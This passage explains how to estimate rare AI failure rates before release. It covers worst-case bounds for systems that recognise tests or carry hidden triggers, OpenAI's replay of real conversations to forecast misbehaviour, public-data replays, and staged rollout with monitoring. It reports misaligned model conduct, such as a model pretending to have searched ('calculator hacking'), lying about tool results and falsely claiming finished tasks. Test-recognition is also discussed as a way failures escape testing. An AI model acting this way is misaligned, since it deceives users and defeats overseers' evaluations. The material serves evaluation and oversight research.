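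The shop can compensate with more test runs if it can limit how much more common any kind of request is in use than in the test. The reasoning is the same as for bounded weights in importance sampling. If no kind of request is more than 30 times as common in use as in the test, the shop needs about 90,000 clean runs instead of 3,000 to certify the 0.1% tolerance. No such limit exists for a kind of request that the test could never produce.

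*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how badly a test can mislead when a system's behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Let t be the probability that a test run meets the condition, and u the probability that a run in use does. (Srivastava writes ε and δ for these, which here already mean the tolerance and the error probability.) Let L be the difference in average loss between runs that meet the condition and runs that don't. After m independent test runs, the tester estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that, however the tester computes the estimate, its average error in the worst case is at least

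(uL/4) × (1 − t)^m.

The proof compares two systems. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except when the condition holds. Their losses in use differ by at least uL. The chance that all m test runs miss the condition is (1 − t)^m, and in that case the two systems produce the same results, so the tester can only guess which one is being tested. Any estimate lies on one side of the midpoint between the two losses. If the true system is equally likely to be either one, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time, and it is then off by at least uL/2. Multiplying ½ by uL/2 gives the uL/4 in the bound. (Adding up the errors on both sides directly would double it.)

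Suppose the shop opens a telephone line after the test, and transcribed calls now make up half of all requests (u = 50%), though they were only one in 10,000 test runs (t = 0.01%). The successor might fail on every transcript or on none. With L = 1 and m = 3,000 runs, the factor (1 − t)^m is 0.74, and the average error is at least nine percentage points in one of these two cases. With 30,000 runs, the factor falls to 0.05 and the bound to 0.6 points. Testing therefore begins to work once m is several times 1/t, as in the zero-failure bound.

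Srivastava's assumptions describe a tester in an unusually weak position, and a developer can escape several of them:

- *The tester samples only from the test distribution.* A developer who thinks of snow or telephone calls can put them into half of the test runs.
- *The tester never sees inputs from use.* A developer with a running predecessor has records of them. If half of real requests are transcripts, ten real requests will almost certainly include one.
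- *The tester sees only outputs.* The developer can also examine the weights and activations.
- *The unsafe system gives no sign of itself when the condition is absent.* Training usually changes other behaviour too, though nothing guarantees a detectable trace.

Srivastava also acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case systems and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case, where the condition is scattered over the inputs as if at random. But such a condition would be about as rare in use as in the test, so the bound would be proportional to t instead of u. To make a condition both impossible to find and common in use, Srivastava has to assume that someone with a secret cryptographic key feeds triggering inputs to the deployed system.

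The paper also calculates how many samples a tester needs with a probe that detects the condition from the system's internals, but that figure is unreliable because the formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. If the condition holds in 10% of runs and the probe is right 90% of the time, the formula's estimate of the loss when the condition holds is a weighted average of the correct value (56%) and the loss for other runs (44%).

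Some differences between tests and actual use are unavoidable because some conditions arise only after release, such as a new product feature or a new kind of fraud. The extreme case is a system that recognises tests. If it fails only when it sees no sign of a test, then t, the chance that a test run triggers the failure, is zero, and (1 − t)^m, the chance that all m runs miss it, is 1 however many runs there are. Tests can provide evidence about such a failure only if they are realistic enough for the system to mistake them for actual use.

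### Replaying the predecessor's conversations

Records of real use offer a way to reduce both the shift in inputs and the signs of a test. In June 2026, OpenAI described such a method in a summary, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and a full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

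1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the predecessor, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the successor write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the successor and compare.

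Williams and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and removed identifying information. They excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, and 9 concerned misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. A GPT-5 model graded the replies.

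The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 (54%). The simulation was right on all five changes where the two methods differed, which would happen about 3% of the time if they were equally good. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the existing test found no unsafe replies from any version and so couldn't predict a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the existing test on 16.

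According to OpenAI, the forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a developer can also forecast without running the successor, by assuming that every rate will stay the same as the predecessor's. For GPT-5.4, the release that Williams and colleagues studied most closely, the simulation was no better overall than this assumption (p = 0.66). It was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. The developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so this advantage is hard to use.

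The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The predecessor's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how much one can rely on the method in its present form.

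Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the replayed and real rates must then come from the simulation, not from a change in what users ask. The results suggest that most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and production software. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in inputs therefore caused limited error between these versions, which people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do.

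The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but not all predate its release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. The corrections weakened the evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than the existing test, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the researchers no longer count that result as confirmed.

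When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests. This is evidence that replayed conversations are realistic, though a model could still react to cues that its answers didn't reveal.

The shop would find it harder to replay its agent's work than a chat. The simulation covers only the next reply, whereas a refund takes many steps, each of which depends on what the order database returns and what the customer says. If the successor were connected to the live systems, it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, a model asked to pick the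 real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### The lowest rates that replay can detect

OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The lowest measurable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, because the audit first has to detect them. Williams and colleagues assumed that it detects any new kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out new kinds occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it found calculator hacking in the simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common.

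OpenAI still considers adversarial tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and analysis aimed at particular disasters necessary for rare and severe failures. It points out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance of missing it is 90%). Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could replay risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. They add that even this would fail if the successor had new abilities that the old conversations don't lead it to use.

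### Using public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to a developer's records. In the follow-up study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories and compared the results with the models' real rates.

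Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Because the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, this is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too coarse to certify a tolerance. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private data on three of the models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the predictions from WildChat correctly identified which one misbehaved more.

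The six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had prediction errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. Since nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors presumably account for much of this figure. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so an auditor of the refund agent would learn little from it.

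Sheahan and Carroll note that, in line with the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing a behaviour only if it occurs in at least about 0.003% of conversations.

### Gradual release as continued sampling

Running the successor on real requests removes doubts about whether the test inputs are realistic and whether the agent has recognised a test. If the shop sends the successor a random 1% of its 10,000 daily requests, it collects 3,000 real runs in 30 days. If none of them fails, they support the same 0.1% certificate as 3,000 test runs. The grader can still err, and a fraud campaign can still make the runs statistically dependent.

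The 1% must be a random sample. If the shop starts with its own employees or its most patient customers, it has again sampled from a different distribution. It should also compare the successor with the predecessor over the same days. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. An anytime-valid test suits this comparison because the shop will look at the results every day.

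Monitoring continues the sampling after full release, when customers and fraudsters adapt to the new agent. Grading every run may cost too much, so Dobi and colleagues draw a daily sample that favours widely seen and suspicious content, and weight each item to correct for this. Every item has some chance of selection, even if it has no risk score. If a weekly change is large enough, the system alerts an employee. Because false alarms can look like a rise in a rare violation, the team regrades the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real. The shop could check large refunds more often in the same way.

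Unlike a test, gradual release finds failures by letting them happen in actual use. It therefore cannot prevent the first failure, but a small first stage limits the damage before the shop notices. Suppose the successor makes an unchecked payment on 0.1% of requests, and the shop notices such a payment only when the accounts arrive 14 days later. During those 14 days, the successor would make about 140 more unchecked payments at full traffic, but only one or two at 1% of traffic.

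Gradual release is acceptable for failures that are cheap, reversible and quickly noticed, such as an occasional wrong refund. It is unacceptable when one failure would ruin the shop, as refunding every order would. It also works badly for harm that can't be undone or that stays hidden, such as a leak of customers' addresses, since monitoring may not detect it until long after the successor has taken over all the traffic. Gradual release also provides little early evidence about rare failures. If the successor would refund every order once in a million requests, there is a 99.7% chance that this wouldn't happen during a month at 1% of traffic.

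The shop can sometimes limit a ruinous failure to a loss it can survive and learn from. If the bank allows at most 50 refunds an hour, an agent that tries to refund the whole database will lose a limited amount and trigger an alarm. The shop then has to confirm that the limit works, which it can test without waiting for the agent to fail.
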